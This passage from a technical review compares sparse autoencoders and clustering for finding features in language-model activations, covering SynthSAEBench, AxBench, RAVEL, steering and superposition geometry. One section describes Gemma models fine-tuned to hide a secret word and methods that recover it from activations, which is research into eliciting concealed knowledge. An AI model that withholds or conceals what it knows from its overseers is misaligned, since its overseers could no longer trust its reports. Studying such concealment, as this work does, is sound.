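Researchers can compare latents directly with the true features when the activations are artificial. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 features, with 34 active on average. Some features were correlated, and 10,880 belonged to hierarchies. The activations were constructed as sums of directions, which is the kind of data sparse autoencoders are designed for.

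The researchers trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and measured how well the latent detected it. The best type reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

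The best detector was a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has to reconstruct activations both with its whole dictionary and with only the first part, encouraging it to put general features first. It explained less variance than the other types. The type that explained the most, which selects its latents one after another, had some of the least accurate latents. When the researchers increased interference by reducing the number of dimensions, this type explained more variance but its latents got worse.

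Neither this test nor the one by Korznikov and colleagues included clustering, but we can calculate an upper limit on how well it would do. Each input has 34 active features on average and belongs to one cluster. If each cluster stands for one feature, the clusters can account for at most one in 34 occurrences of features, or about 3%, whatever the value of K.

Both methods tend to miss rare features, but in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types each recovered less than 10%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered three of 3,200.

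### What counts in favour of latents

These results show that a latent can be wrong in many ways, but autoencoders can also find the true features under suitable conditions. They recovered four independent features and 50 correlated ones exactly, and 3,200 features in 100 dimensions almost completely. K-means could not have given each feature its own cluster in any of these cases, because the features occurred together.

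Interventions provide evidence from real models. In the example of "short", deleting part of one latent's direction removed that latent's effect on the model's spelling. This exposed a fault in the dictionary but also showed that the "starts with S" direction affects what the model does.

The best-known large study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. One latent was active on both descriptions and photographs of the Golden Gate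 Bridge. Changing the strength of latents changed the model's output in ways that fitted their interpretations.

A latent that responds to a bridge in both text and pictures can't just be detecting a particular token, unlike most latents in random networks, so it is much more likely to reflect something the model learned. But changing a latent shows only that its direction influences the output, which could also be true of a direction that mixes two features or covers half of one.

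The evidence from scaling is less direct. The training loss fell predictably as Templeton and colleagues used more computing power, and larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. But the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, and the artificial examples show that both can improve while the latents get worse. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million in use. The researchers describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack a rigorous way to check whether it reflects the model's computations.

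Sparse autoencoders were still the standard method in 2026, when *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* called them the dominant answer to whether features in superposition can be separated. But the paper distinguishes what can be recovered in principle from what sparse autoencoders recover in practice. It also cites evidence that nested dictionaries such as Matryoshka reduce absorption.

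Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features are useful for detecting concepts and changing a model's behaviour in particular settings. They rank claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in the activations to claims that it explains the network's computation. A good description of a latent supports only a weak claim, because the network may not use the property described. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output, and the same standard applies to clusters.

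## Tasks on which clusters do as well as sparse autoencoders or better

Clusters have matched or beaten sparse autoencoder latents in several published tests. The best result for clusters is in concept detection, the task of distinguishing texts that contain a concept from texts that do not.

### Detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 concepts, such as references to debugging or biographical information about a person, taken from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model answered ordinary instructions and worked the concept into its answers. Most of the texts without the concept are the studied model's own answers to other instructions, but the test set also includes harder ones that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. Each concept has 144 labelled training texts and about 72 test texts.

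Rumbelow ran this test on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, using regions from Exemplar Partitioning. She scored a text for a region by taking the highest cosine similarity between the region's mean and any token's centred activation vector. For each concept, she measured how well every region separated the 144 training texts, kept the best one, and used only that region to score the test texts. She used the labels only to choose among regions, not to build them. Wu and colleagues had chosen latents in the same way, scoring each text by the latent's highest activation on any token.

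The measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, counting a tie as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The text with the concept scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

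| Method | Use of the labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | To fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Best of 5,796 regions | To choose a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | To fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.921 |
| Best of 16,384 latents | To choose a latent | 0.911 |
| Best of 226 regions | To choose a region | 0.889 |
| Latent whose description gave the concept | None | 0.755 |

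The best set of regions came within 0.009 of the linear probe's score and took 3.6 million tokens to build, about a thousandth of the number used to train the autoencoder.

The lead over the latents is less secure. Rumbelow tried five partition sizes, each with means and with exemplars, and five of the ten versions beat 0.911. She built the regions from the instruction-tuned model used in the test, but the latents came from an autoencoder trained on the base model. Wu and colleagues note that this is common practice, because no autoencoder was available for the tuned model, but the mismatch could still lower the latents' score.

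The scoring may also favour regions. A latent scores zero on any text where it never activates. If it were active on 29 of 36 texts with the concept and on none without it, its AUROC would be only 0.90, because the remaining seven would tie with every text that lacks the concept. A region gives every text a graded score, so it could rank those seven correctly.

### What a good detector shows about features

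A region can detect a concept well without corresponding to it. With 226 regions and 500 concepts, many concepts must share a region, yet the average AUROC was 0.889. For example, a region for software in general could separate texts about debugging from answers to unrelated instructions, and it could also detect several other programming concepts.

Counting words scored 0.931, so most of these concepts can be detected clearly from the words in a text. Wu and colleagues suggest that the word counts pick up regularities in text written by language models. They also say that the automatic descriptions favour concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones. A concept tied to particular tokens is likely to dominate the activation vector of at least one token, which is enough because a text's score is the highest score among its tokens.

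The test also treats each region's mean as a direction, so a token can score highly for several regions at once, regardless of which one it belongs to. This removes the restriction to one cluster per token, and the result depends on whether the means point along useful directions.

Cluster centroids can recover the direction of a dominant feature. In the earlier example with topic, language and tense, the mean of all the activation vectors is (1.5, 0.75, 0.25), and the centroid of the medical cluster is (3, 0.75, 0.25). Subtracting the mean from the centroid leaves (1.5, 0, 0), which is the direction of the medical feature. Language and tense vary freely within the cluster, so they average out. A single exemplar keeps its own language and tense, which may be why means did better than exemplars at every size Rumbelow tested. With 5,796 regions, exemplars reached only 0.832.

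Averaging within clusters works less well for weaker features. In the same example, a latent with the direction for French would have an AUROC of 1 for French. With two clusters, the AUROC is 0.5 because neither centroid carries information about French. With four, the best cluster for French contains either French medical text or French non-medical text, and either gives 0.75. The French medical cluster, for instance, ranks French non-medical inputs below English medical ones. Eight clusters also give 0.75.

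### Finding a hidden word

Rumbelow's second test is to find a word that a model knows but avoids saying. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says it, even if the user guesses correctly. The word does not appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

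Rumbelow used a set of 21 such models and searched each one in four steps:

1. Collect layer 32 activations from 500 conversations, only at the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns.
2. Run the original model, without the extra training, on the same conversations and collect its activations at the same positions.
3. Partition the activations and keep the regions that contain vectors from the trained model but none from the original.
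4. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the cosine similarity between its embedding (the vector the model stores for it) and the region's mean.

In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 of those the word came first. For "book" and "song", the top tokens were related words such as "novels" and "musicians". Counting these, the search succeeded in 19 models. It failed for "rock" and "salt", even in the six other layers Rumbelow checked.

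Rumbelow already knew the secret word when she searched the candidates for these regions. Another rule, which did not use the word, selected the two regions with the largest excess of vectors from the trained model. The word was among their top four tokens in 13 of the 21 models (62%). In a few trials, she also gave the top region's tokens to a language model and asked it to guess the word. This helped with "gold", "smile" and "moon" but hurt with "chair", where the region's tokens were "Sure" and "OK", and with "flag", where the guess was often "banner".

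It is hard to say whether latents would have done worse. Cywiński and colleagues mapped the five most active latents to words and found the secret word in at least one of ten replies for 55% of their models. The logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into next-token scores, found it for 75% with five guesses per reply. But these methods were applied to the words of the reply instead of the formatting tokens, used a different number of guesses, and involved no comparison with the original model. Another language model guessed the secret word from the hints alone for 95% of the models, so the word was not well hidden.

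The extra training may also have made the word unusually easy to read. In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues warn that small training sets can leave artificial biases in a model's activations, which would make methods that read them look better than they are. They therefore added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data. If the 21 models were trained without such an addition, the secret would probably be harder to find in a model that had learned it during ordinary training.

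The choice of positions suits clustering very well. The current token usually has a large effect on the activation vector, but here it is always one of two formatting tokens, so the rest of the vector mostly reflects the context and whatever the extra training added. The features that usually dominate a cluster therefore don't obscure the secret word.

### Telling real clusters from decoys

The researcher who built the tree of Qwen clusters described earlier also tested whether the members of each cluster have something recognisable in common. In each trial, a language model was given two sets of 20 short passages, with one token marked in each passage. One set held the 20 most typical members of a single cluster, and the other held one passage from each of 20 different clusters. The model had to pick the single-cluster set.

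Accuracy on the clusters was about 97% over 500 trials, where guessing would give 50%, and it was already close to this with only 64 clusters. In the same test on a sparse autoencoder for the same layer, with 65,536 latents, accuracy was about 79%. We might expect the opposite, since an autoencoder with a thousand times as many entries should have narrower and more uniform latents.

The researcher suggests that the result may reflect how selective the top 20 passages were, rather than how well either method finds features. The 64 clusters divided about 10.3 million activation vectors, or 161,000 each, so the top 20 were about 0.01% of a cluster. For the autoencoder, the researcher had only 2.55 million activations, or about 39 per latent, so the top 20 were about half of a latent's activations. They would therefore have included many passages that activated the latent only weakly, which are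 often hard to interpret.

The size of this effect is uncertain. In the figure of 39, each activation counts toward only one latent. If the 2.55 million are tokens, and each token activates several latents, the average latent's top 20 came from several times as many passages. A fairer comparison would take the top 20 from an equal number of random members of every cluster and every latent. At the lowest level of the tree, with 2,048 clusters, the top 20 were still only about 0.4% of a cluster.

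Even without this problem, the test would be easy for clusters. Many clusters consist of occurrences of one word, while the marked tokens in the decoy set come from 20 clusters and so will usually be different words. Grouping tokens by spelling, without using any activations, would probably score close to 100%. Running the same test on a network with random weights would show how much of the 97% depends on what Qwen learned.

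A high score also doesn't rule out the faults that the argument from superposition predicts. Twenty passages of French medical text look coherent, even though their cluster combines two features, French and medical text, and contains only some of the examples of each. Twenty occurrences of "in" from medical contexts also look coherent, even though the other occurrences of "in" are in other clusters.

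### Replacing an activation with a centroid

The same researcher tested whether centroids affect what Qwen writes. The intervention replaces the activation vector after layer 20 at the last token of a prompt. The new vector has the direction of a chosen centroid and is as far from the mean of the data as the original was. Qwen then continues the text.

One cluster consists mostly of the token "org" in Java code, where it begins the names of many software packages. Given a prompt that ended in "import java", the model continued with packages whose names begin with "java" without the replacement, and with "org" after it. A second cluster contains full stops at the ends of sentences. When the researcher put its centroid at the end of a prompt that broke off after "was", the model began a new sentence with a capital letter.

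In both cases, the model continued as if the last token had come from the chosen cluster. Although the centroid is an average, it was evidently close enough to a real activation for the later layers to use. But these are two selected examples, with no count of how often the method works and no comparison with the centroids of other clusters.

The replacement also changes everything at that position at once. Inserting the full activation vector from a real occurrence of "org" would presumably have much the same effect, and nobody would call that vector one feature. To attribute the effect to a single property, the researcher would have to change only that property, as in RAVEL, where one region per token did badly.

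### Adding local directions to each cluster

Some of what a centroid averages away can be recovered by describing how the vectors in a cluster vary around it. Shafran and colleagues do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It assumes that each activation vector x comes from one of K regions, and that a vector from region c has the form

x = μ_c + W_c z + ε.

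Here μ_c is the region's centroid, and W_c is a d × R matrix whose columns are local directions. The R numbers in z measure how far x lies along each direction. The noise ε is independent for each coordinate. The model assumes that z and ε are normally distributed, so it represents each region as a stretched Gaussian cloud. In the paper's large models, R is 10.

To fit the model, the researchers started from k-means centroids and random local directions, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They used 100 million activation vectors for each model, from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B.

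The mixture assigns a vector to the region that most probably produced it, which may not be the region with the nearest centroid. Suppose one region is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and another is centred at (4, 3), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The point (4, 0) is 4 units from the first centroid and 3 from the second, so k-means would assign it to the second region. But it is one standard deviation from the first centroid and six from the second, so the mixture assigns it to the first.

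In the example with topic, language and tense, a mixture with two regions and two local directions in each could represent all eight activation vectors. The centroids would separate medical from non-medical text, and the local directions would represent language and tense. The mixture can represent features that are active together within a region, because several local coordinates can be large at once. However, the individual columns of W_c have no fixed meaning, because rotating them leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The data determine only the space the columns span.

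Local directions often pick out narrower topics within a region's theme. In Gemma, moving an activation towards the centroid of a region about sleep makes words such as "apnea" and "sleepless" more likely, while the region's local directions separate sleep disorders from waking up. In Llama, one region is centred on the word "National", and one of its directions favours sports leagues while another favours committees and congresses.

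The local directions also reduce reconstruction error. K-means with the same number of clusters had a mean squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of the mixture. With 32,000 regions, the mixture did better than a public sparse autoencoder in two of the four layers and worse in the other two. The two methods differed in size, since 32,000 regions with ten directions each require 352,000 stored vectors, while the Gemma autoencoders had about 65,000 latents. In layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 clusters had less than a third of the autoencoder's error, which suggests that this autoencoder fit the activations poorly.

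### Where the model keeps a fact

The most informative test of the mixtures is to find which part of an activation vector carries a given variable. The variables are three of RAVEL's facts about cities and the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. The score is how often an edit has the intended effect on the model's answer, which is either to change it or to leave it the same.

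| Variable, in Gemma-2-2B | SAE | PCA | Mixture, centroids only | Full mixture | Supervised search for directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 86 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 59 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the correct option | 64.9 | 77.9 | 39 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The full mixture beat the autoencoder on all four variables, and did so in Llama too. Removing the local directions made almost no difference to accuracy for the facts about cities but roughly halved it for the position of the correct option. Information about an activation's region was enough to change the continent the model gave for a city, but not which option it chose.

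The success on continents seems to conflict with Rumbelow's RAVEL result, where regions scored no better than meaningless directions. However, the scores come from different versions of the test, and Rumbelow built her regions from general text, while Shafran and colleagues fitted new mixtures to the benchmark's own training prompts, with only 25 or 50 regions for the city questions. When every prompt is about a city, the largest remaining differences may be between cities, and cities on the same continent could easily fall into the same regions. Swapping two centroids would then change what those groups of cities have in common. So few regions could not give every country its own, which may be why the scores are much lower for country than for continent.

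The autoencoder did not have this advantage, because it was trained on general text. Its lower scores therefore do not show that a sum of latents describes these activations less well than a region with local directions does.

The city questions may not have required the mixture's separate regions. The researchers also fitted a single factor analysis to all the data, with one centre and one set of directions, and it matched the mixture on these questions. It reached only 35% on the multiple-choice questions, which they take as evidence that harder variables need separate directions in each region. But PCA also uses one set of directions for all inputs, and it reached 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, where the mixture reached 70.5%. The single factor analysis had no more directions than one region of the mixture, so it may have failed because it had too few.

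The comparison with centroids alone is more convincing because it is between two versions of the same description. Its result also fits the earlier account that a question's subject dominates its activation vector.

### How much of a description people can read

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each method's description a person can interpret. They broke 50 activation vectors into parts with each method and labelled every part as interpretable or not. A mixture gives two parts, the centroid and the combined local offset, while an autoencoder gives one part for each active latent. They then divided the summed length of the interpretable parts by the summed length of all the parts. This ratio averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the autoencoders.

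The researchers judged the two methods differently. They counted a latent as interpretable if its existing description, from a public website, fitted the token in its context. A language model made these judgements, and graduate students checked a sample. A latent with a poor description therefore failed even if it responded to something clear. Poor descriptions are probably common, since in AxBench the latent whose description had supplied the concept scored only 0.755. For a mixture, the researchers wrote a new description of each centroid from texts typical of its region. Students then judged whether the local offset placed the activation near others that shared a concept absent from the region's most distant members.

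The formula also gives a higher share to descriptions with one large part. If a centroid has length 10 and the local offset has length 3, the share is 10/13, or 0.77, even if nobody can interpret the local offset. Centroids are positions in activation space, so their length includes the offset shared by all activations. The autoencoder's decoder has a constant vector that can absorb this shared offset, but the autoencoder's share counts only its latents.

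An interpretable part of an activation can still combine several features. For example, the centroid for French medical text would count as wholly interpretable, so an autoencoder that represented the same input with one latent for French and one for medicine could not score higher. The share measures how easily people can describe an activation, which matters in practice, but it doesn't measure whether the method separates the features they describe.

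### Steering

Researchers steer a model by changing its activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. Shafran and colleagues compared steering with 250 random centroids and with 250 random latents in each of four layers. For centroids, they moved the activation vector x part of the way to a centroid μ_c, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ_c, where α is between 0 and 1. For latents, they used the standard method of adding a multiple of the latent's direction to x. The steered model continued the words "I think that", and a language model scored how well the result expressed the concept and its fluency.

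In Gemma, the median score for centroids was roughly twice that for latents. In Llama, it was about a third higher, but only in the later of the two layers. Text steered with centroids expressed the concept more strongly but was usually a little less fluent. Prompting the model did better than either method.

Moving towards a centroid changes every feature. In the earlier example, the French, past-tense, non-medical input was (0, 1.5, 0.5). Moving it halfway to the medical centroid, (3, 0.75, 0.25), gives (1.5, 1.125, 0.375), which is more medical but less French. Moving it along the medical feature's own direction instead, by half that feature's strength, gives (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and leaves the other features unchanged. The prompt "I think that" contains almost nothing worth preserving, so changing the other features hardly hurts performance on the test.

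Descriptions matter here as well, because the score depends on whether the text matches the description. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped latents that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. On AxBench, these latents steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. In the original AxBench results, latents had averaged 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.615 for LoRA and 0.894 for prompting.

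The two results are compatible because Jørgensen and Hansen selected their latents, whereas Shafran and colleagues drew theirs at random. An average latent with an automatic description steers poorly, but some latents steer well once someone has found out what they do. The advantage of centroids over latents may therefore come partly from better descriptions. Latents that detect a concept well do not necessarily steer well. In AxBench, the latents that best detected each concept steered slightly worse than the latents from whose descriptions the concept was taken.

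### Concepts that cover several regions

The mixtures have separate regions for happiness and surprise, so a researcher looking for emotions in general has to collect a group of neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues do this by linking each centroid to its nearest neighbours and following the links outwards from a chosen region.

They found that 61% of the regions they checked shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 36% with at least two. They do not report how often regions chosen at random share a theme, so we cannot tell how much of this overlap is due to the regions being close together. For the other 39%, following the links to those neighbours would lead to a different subject.

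The researchers see these neighbourhoods as evidence that some concepts have a curved or many-sided shape that no single direction can capture. The same distances between centroids would appear if emotional content were one strong feature and the particular emotion a weaker one. Regions for different emotions would then lie close together because they share the strong feature, and the direction of that feature would be enough to represent "emotions".

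### Dominant content and separate parts

Clusters did well when the target was among the largest influences on the activations the researchers compared. In AxBench, the concept had to stand out at only one token in a text. In the search for hidden words, every vector came from one of the same two formatting tokens. In the test on continents, every prompt was about a city. These large influences are often enough to answer questions such as what a passage is about or what a model's hidden word is.

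Other tasks require separating an activation into its parts. A method that detects French in texts on any subject has to find what French recipes and French court rulings share, although their vectors may be far apart. Changing a city's continent while keeping its language requires separating two facts that one vector encodes. Identifying the position of the correct option is even harder, because that position varies within every subject.

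Whether a property is dominant depends on which activations the researcher compares. In the example with three features, no cluster corresponds to French if all eight kinds of input are present. But if the researcher keeps only medical texts in the past tense, two vectors remain, (3, 1.5, 0.5) and (3, 0, 0.5), and k-means with K = 2 separates French from English perfectly. This works if the researcher already has a property in mind, knows the stronger features, and can hold them constant. Someone looking for features nobody has named yet would not know what to hold constant.

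## When closeness does carry meaning

The argument from superposition assumes that feature directions overlap because they are crowded, and that which ones overlap is arbitrary. The earlier estimates of noise in cosine similarity made the same assumption by using random directions. If networks instead place related features close together, closeness is more informative than those estimates suggest.

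### Why crowding is not the whole explanation

In some language models, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. On maps of latents, those with related meanings form neighbourhoods, and when a larger dictionary splits a latent, the new latents tend to point in similar directions. Suppose a sparse autoencoder reconstructed every activation vector exactly, and every latent had an accurate description. If directions were merely crowded together, a new layer built from those descriptions with random, nearly orthogonal directions would be equivalent to the original, but it would lack this structure. Copying all the original directions would preserve the structure without explaining it.

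One reply is that correlations between features may explain the arrangement, since the inner products between all pairs of directions determine it except for a rotation. Critics answer that the correlations then contain all the interesting structure, so the theory of superposition explains little of it. Another is that researchers notice circles because they already know them from small networks trained on modular arithmetic. But a circle is a natural way to represent anything that repeats, so circles could appear often even if nobody were looking for them.

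A more radical possibility is that a layer simply places inputs according to their meaning. A sentence about blue boats would then lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. An autoencoder might find directions for "blue" and "boat" even if the network used neither as a unit.

There is good evidence that the arrangement is not random. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped the 16,000 latents of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B by how often they fired within the same 256 tokens, and separately by the cosine similarity of their directions. The two groupings agreed more than they did with shuffled labels, by 954 standard deviations. Latents for code and mathematics, for instance, tended to lie together. With so many latents, even modest agreement would be many standard deviations from chance, so this figure shows that the pattern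 is real but doesn't measure its strength.

Overlap between directions can also match human judgements. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, from the vectors that Gemma 3 models store for each token. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.7. Rescaling the space to remove correlations between its axes lowered this agreement by about 20%. Moving a word along one scale also changed the model's answers about other scales, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. For example, moving "winter" towards beautiful also shifted the model's answers towards kind. People's ratings on these scales are correlated too, so these side effects may reflect meaning rather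 than just interference.

### How interference can help

Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help a network recover features that tend to occur together, whereas the standard account treats it as noise that the network has to filter out.

Suppose, for example, that a layer represents three features, "dog", "cat" and "animal", in two dimensions. Each text mentions a dog, a cat or neither, and "animal" is on whenever one of the others is. We can place "animal" halfway between "dog" and "cat", at 60 degrees to each, and give all three directions a length of about 0.82 instead of 1. The inner product of each direction with itself is then 2/3. The inner product of "animal" with either of the others is 1/3, and that of "dog" with "cat" is −1/3.

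A text about a dog has the activation vector "dog" + "animal". Its inner products with the three directions are:

- **Dog:** 2/3 + 1/3 = 1
- **Animal:** 1/3 + 2/3 = 1
- **Cat:** −1/3 + 1/3 = 0

All three readings are exact. "Dog" and "animal" each supply a third of the other's reading, and their effects on "cat" cancel. The readings are exact because the strength of "animal" is always the sum of the other two, so the three strengths vary in only two independent ways. In general, a layer can recover every feature this way, without a nonlinear step, if the strengths vary in no more independent ways than the layer has dimensions.

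In this case, packing doesn't distort similarities either. The cosine similarity between a dog text and a cat text is 0.5, the same as if the three features had separate axes. But each text still activates two features at once, so clustering has the same problem as before.

Correlation alone does not guarantee this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store two pairs of features in two dimensions. The networks tended to put the features in a pair at right angles when they were always active together, and in opposite directions when they were never active together. Prieto and colleagues explain that the features in this setup varied substantially in every direction. Keeping only the two largest directions of variation would have made the features in a pair indistinguishable.

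Text is different, because a few broad topics account for much of the variation in which words occur. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia text, each 20 lines or paragraphs long. They trained autoencoders to compress these lists into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the lists. Each word was a known feature, so the researchers could see where each autoencoder represented it.

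With 200 dimensions, words formed visible groups such as verbs, proper names and sports terms. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay has this effect because helpful interference lets the network use shorter directions. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the squared lengths of the directions add up to about 200 if the network relies fully on this interference, compared with about 10,000 if each feature has to supply its whole reading alone. Language models are often trained with weight decay, so the same pressure may act on them.

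The words for months formed a circle in the network. The raw data showing which passages contained each month also formed a circle, because neighbouring months often appear together. "Christmas" lay near "December", so "December" in a passage strengthened the reading for "Christmas". When all the months appeared, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but did much better when related words were present. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing "Beatles".

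Helpful and harmful interference can occur in the same network. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most common words reasonably well, but 4,073 others needed the nonlinear step. These networks only had to reproduce their inputs, so while they show that co-occurrence is enough to produce meaningful groups, they don't show that it produces all the meaningful groups in language models.

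If correlations determine which features overlap, separately trained networks should arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They studied attacks that exploit interference, making small changes to an input so that a network misclassifies it. The share of these attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. This supports the earlier suspicion that similarity scores calculated for unrelated arrangements underestimate the similarity of networks trained on similar data.

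A cluster can also group inputs whose features are different but related. If one input activates only "December" and another only "Christmas", their activation vectors are close because the two features have similar directions, even though the inputs share no feature. A cluster containing both would reflect a real pattern in the text and in the network's geometry, but the network might have no feature for winter.

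### Telling meaningful overlap from crowding

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference. Incidental interference arises when a network reuses dimensions for features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference reflects a relationship between features, such as the order of the days of the week.

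Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. A list of the five directions doesn't show which ones belong together. The Gram matrix does, but shuffling the features hides its blocks. They instead add up the matrices v_i v_iᵀ for all the features, which gives the same result in any order. The sum scales vectors in the plane by 3/2 and vectors along the line by 2, which separates the two groups.

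The method can detect which features share a space, but not why. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on 3,200 toy networks whose features were independent, so any triangles were incidental. The red, green and blue directions in the first section form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors. To tell incidental triangles from meaningful ones, we need evidence about how the features occur or how the network uses them.

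Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches which features activate together. If it doesn't, the network may be representing a quantity instead of packing separate features. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one US city to another, with each pair appearing only once, so no cities were correlated. A linear readout could still predict the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on. The network was 93% accurate when only the directions for the coordinates were kept, and removing them cut its accuracy from 98% to 22%.

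K-means on these city vectors would group the cities into regions of the country. Closeness would be meaningful, but the network's features would be the two coordinates rather than the regions. This could happen even without superposition.

### Clustering latents instead of inputs

This section has so far mixed two kinds of closeness. Activation vectors are close when the network represents two inputs similarly, and latent directions are close when an autoencoder uses similar vectors to represent two properties. Clustering the latents avoids the problem of co-activation because one input can still activate latents from several groups. For example, "Paris" in a French sentence can activate one latent from a group for languages and another from a group for cities.

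Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used this approach to look for features that need more than one dimension. They exclude features that split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. Their search had three steps:

1. Group an autoencoder's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions.
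2. Reconstruct each activation vector using only the latents in one group, which removes most of what the other features contribute.
3. Plot the reconstructions along their main directions of variation and look for shapes.

Two latents could describe a circle, but both would have to be active at most points on it. A penalty on active latents therefore favours many latents that each cover a short arc. Latents for neighbouring arcs point in similar directions, so clustering can group them together.

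Engels and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a measure of how hard a shape is to break into simpler parts. Few other groups had an obvious meaning. One of the researchers later said that only days and months seemed clearly interesting among about 2,000 groups they examined in Mistral 7B, a larger model. They do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

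They then tested whether Mistral uses its circle. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they changed the starting day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The plane found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted to labelled examples from the same layer, and much better two layers earlier. GPT-2 has circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, so finding a meaningful shape does not show that a model can use it for a particular task.

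*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, by Team Steer, gives a second case. HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups and labels isolated points as noise. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, it found a group of 17 latents: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another layer had a group for days of the week, with an extra latent for "Yesterday". In a third group, the descriptions of individual latents mentioned punctuation, numbers and particular recipes, but the group as a whole was about cooking.

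The compass group combines two kinds of closeness. The four latents for north respond to words such as "north" and "Northern", so they may be pieces of one feature that the autoencoder split. If so, clustering would group the pieces back together. But north and south are different properties, and the closeness of their latents reflects a relationship between them.

Most latents belonged to no group. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of Gemma-2-2B's latents as noise in every layer, and at least 65% of GPT-2's in its best layer. This label means only that a latent has too few close neighbours, so the latent could still be a good feature.

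Clustering latents also inherits the dictionary's errors. It can't recover a feature that the autoencoder missed. If the latent for "short" has absorbed part of the feature "starts with S", the absorbed part affects which latents lie near the "short" latent. A different random seed can produce different latents and therefore different groups. Clustering also still puts each latent in only one group, so a latent for "Sunday" can't be grouped with both the days and religion.

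### Features that are curves or surfaces

A circle of months doesn't fit the working model of one direction per feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) replaces each term in the sum with a point on a curve or surface, called a manifold. An activation vector might then be a point on the circle of months plus a point on a curve for temperature. Manifolds can be in superposition too, if together they need more dimensions than the layer has.

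The researchers describe three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed set of latents serves as coordinates for the whole shape. In shattering, separate latents represent separate parts. Dilution falls between the two, with many partly redundant latents that overlap.

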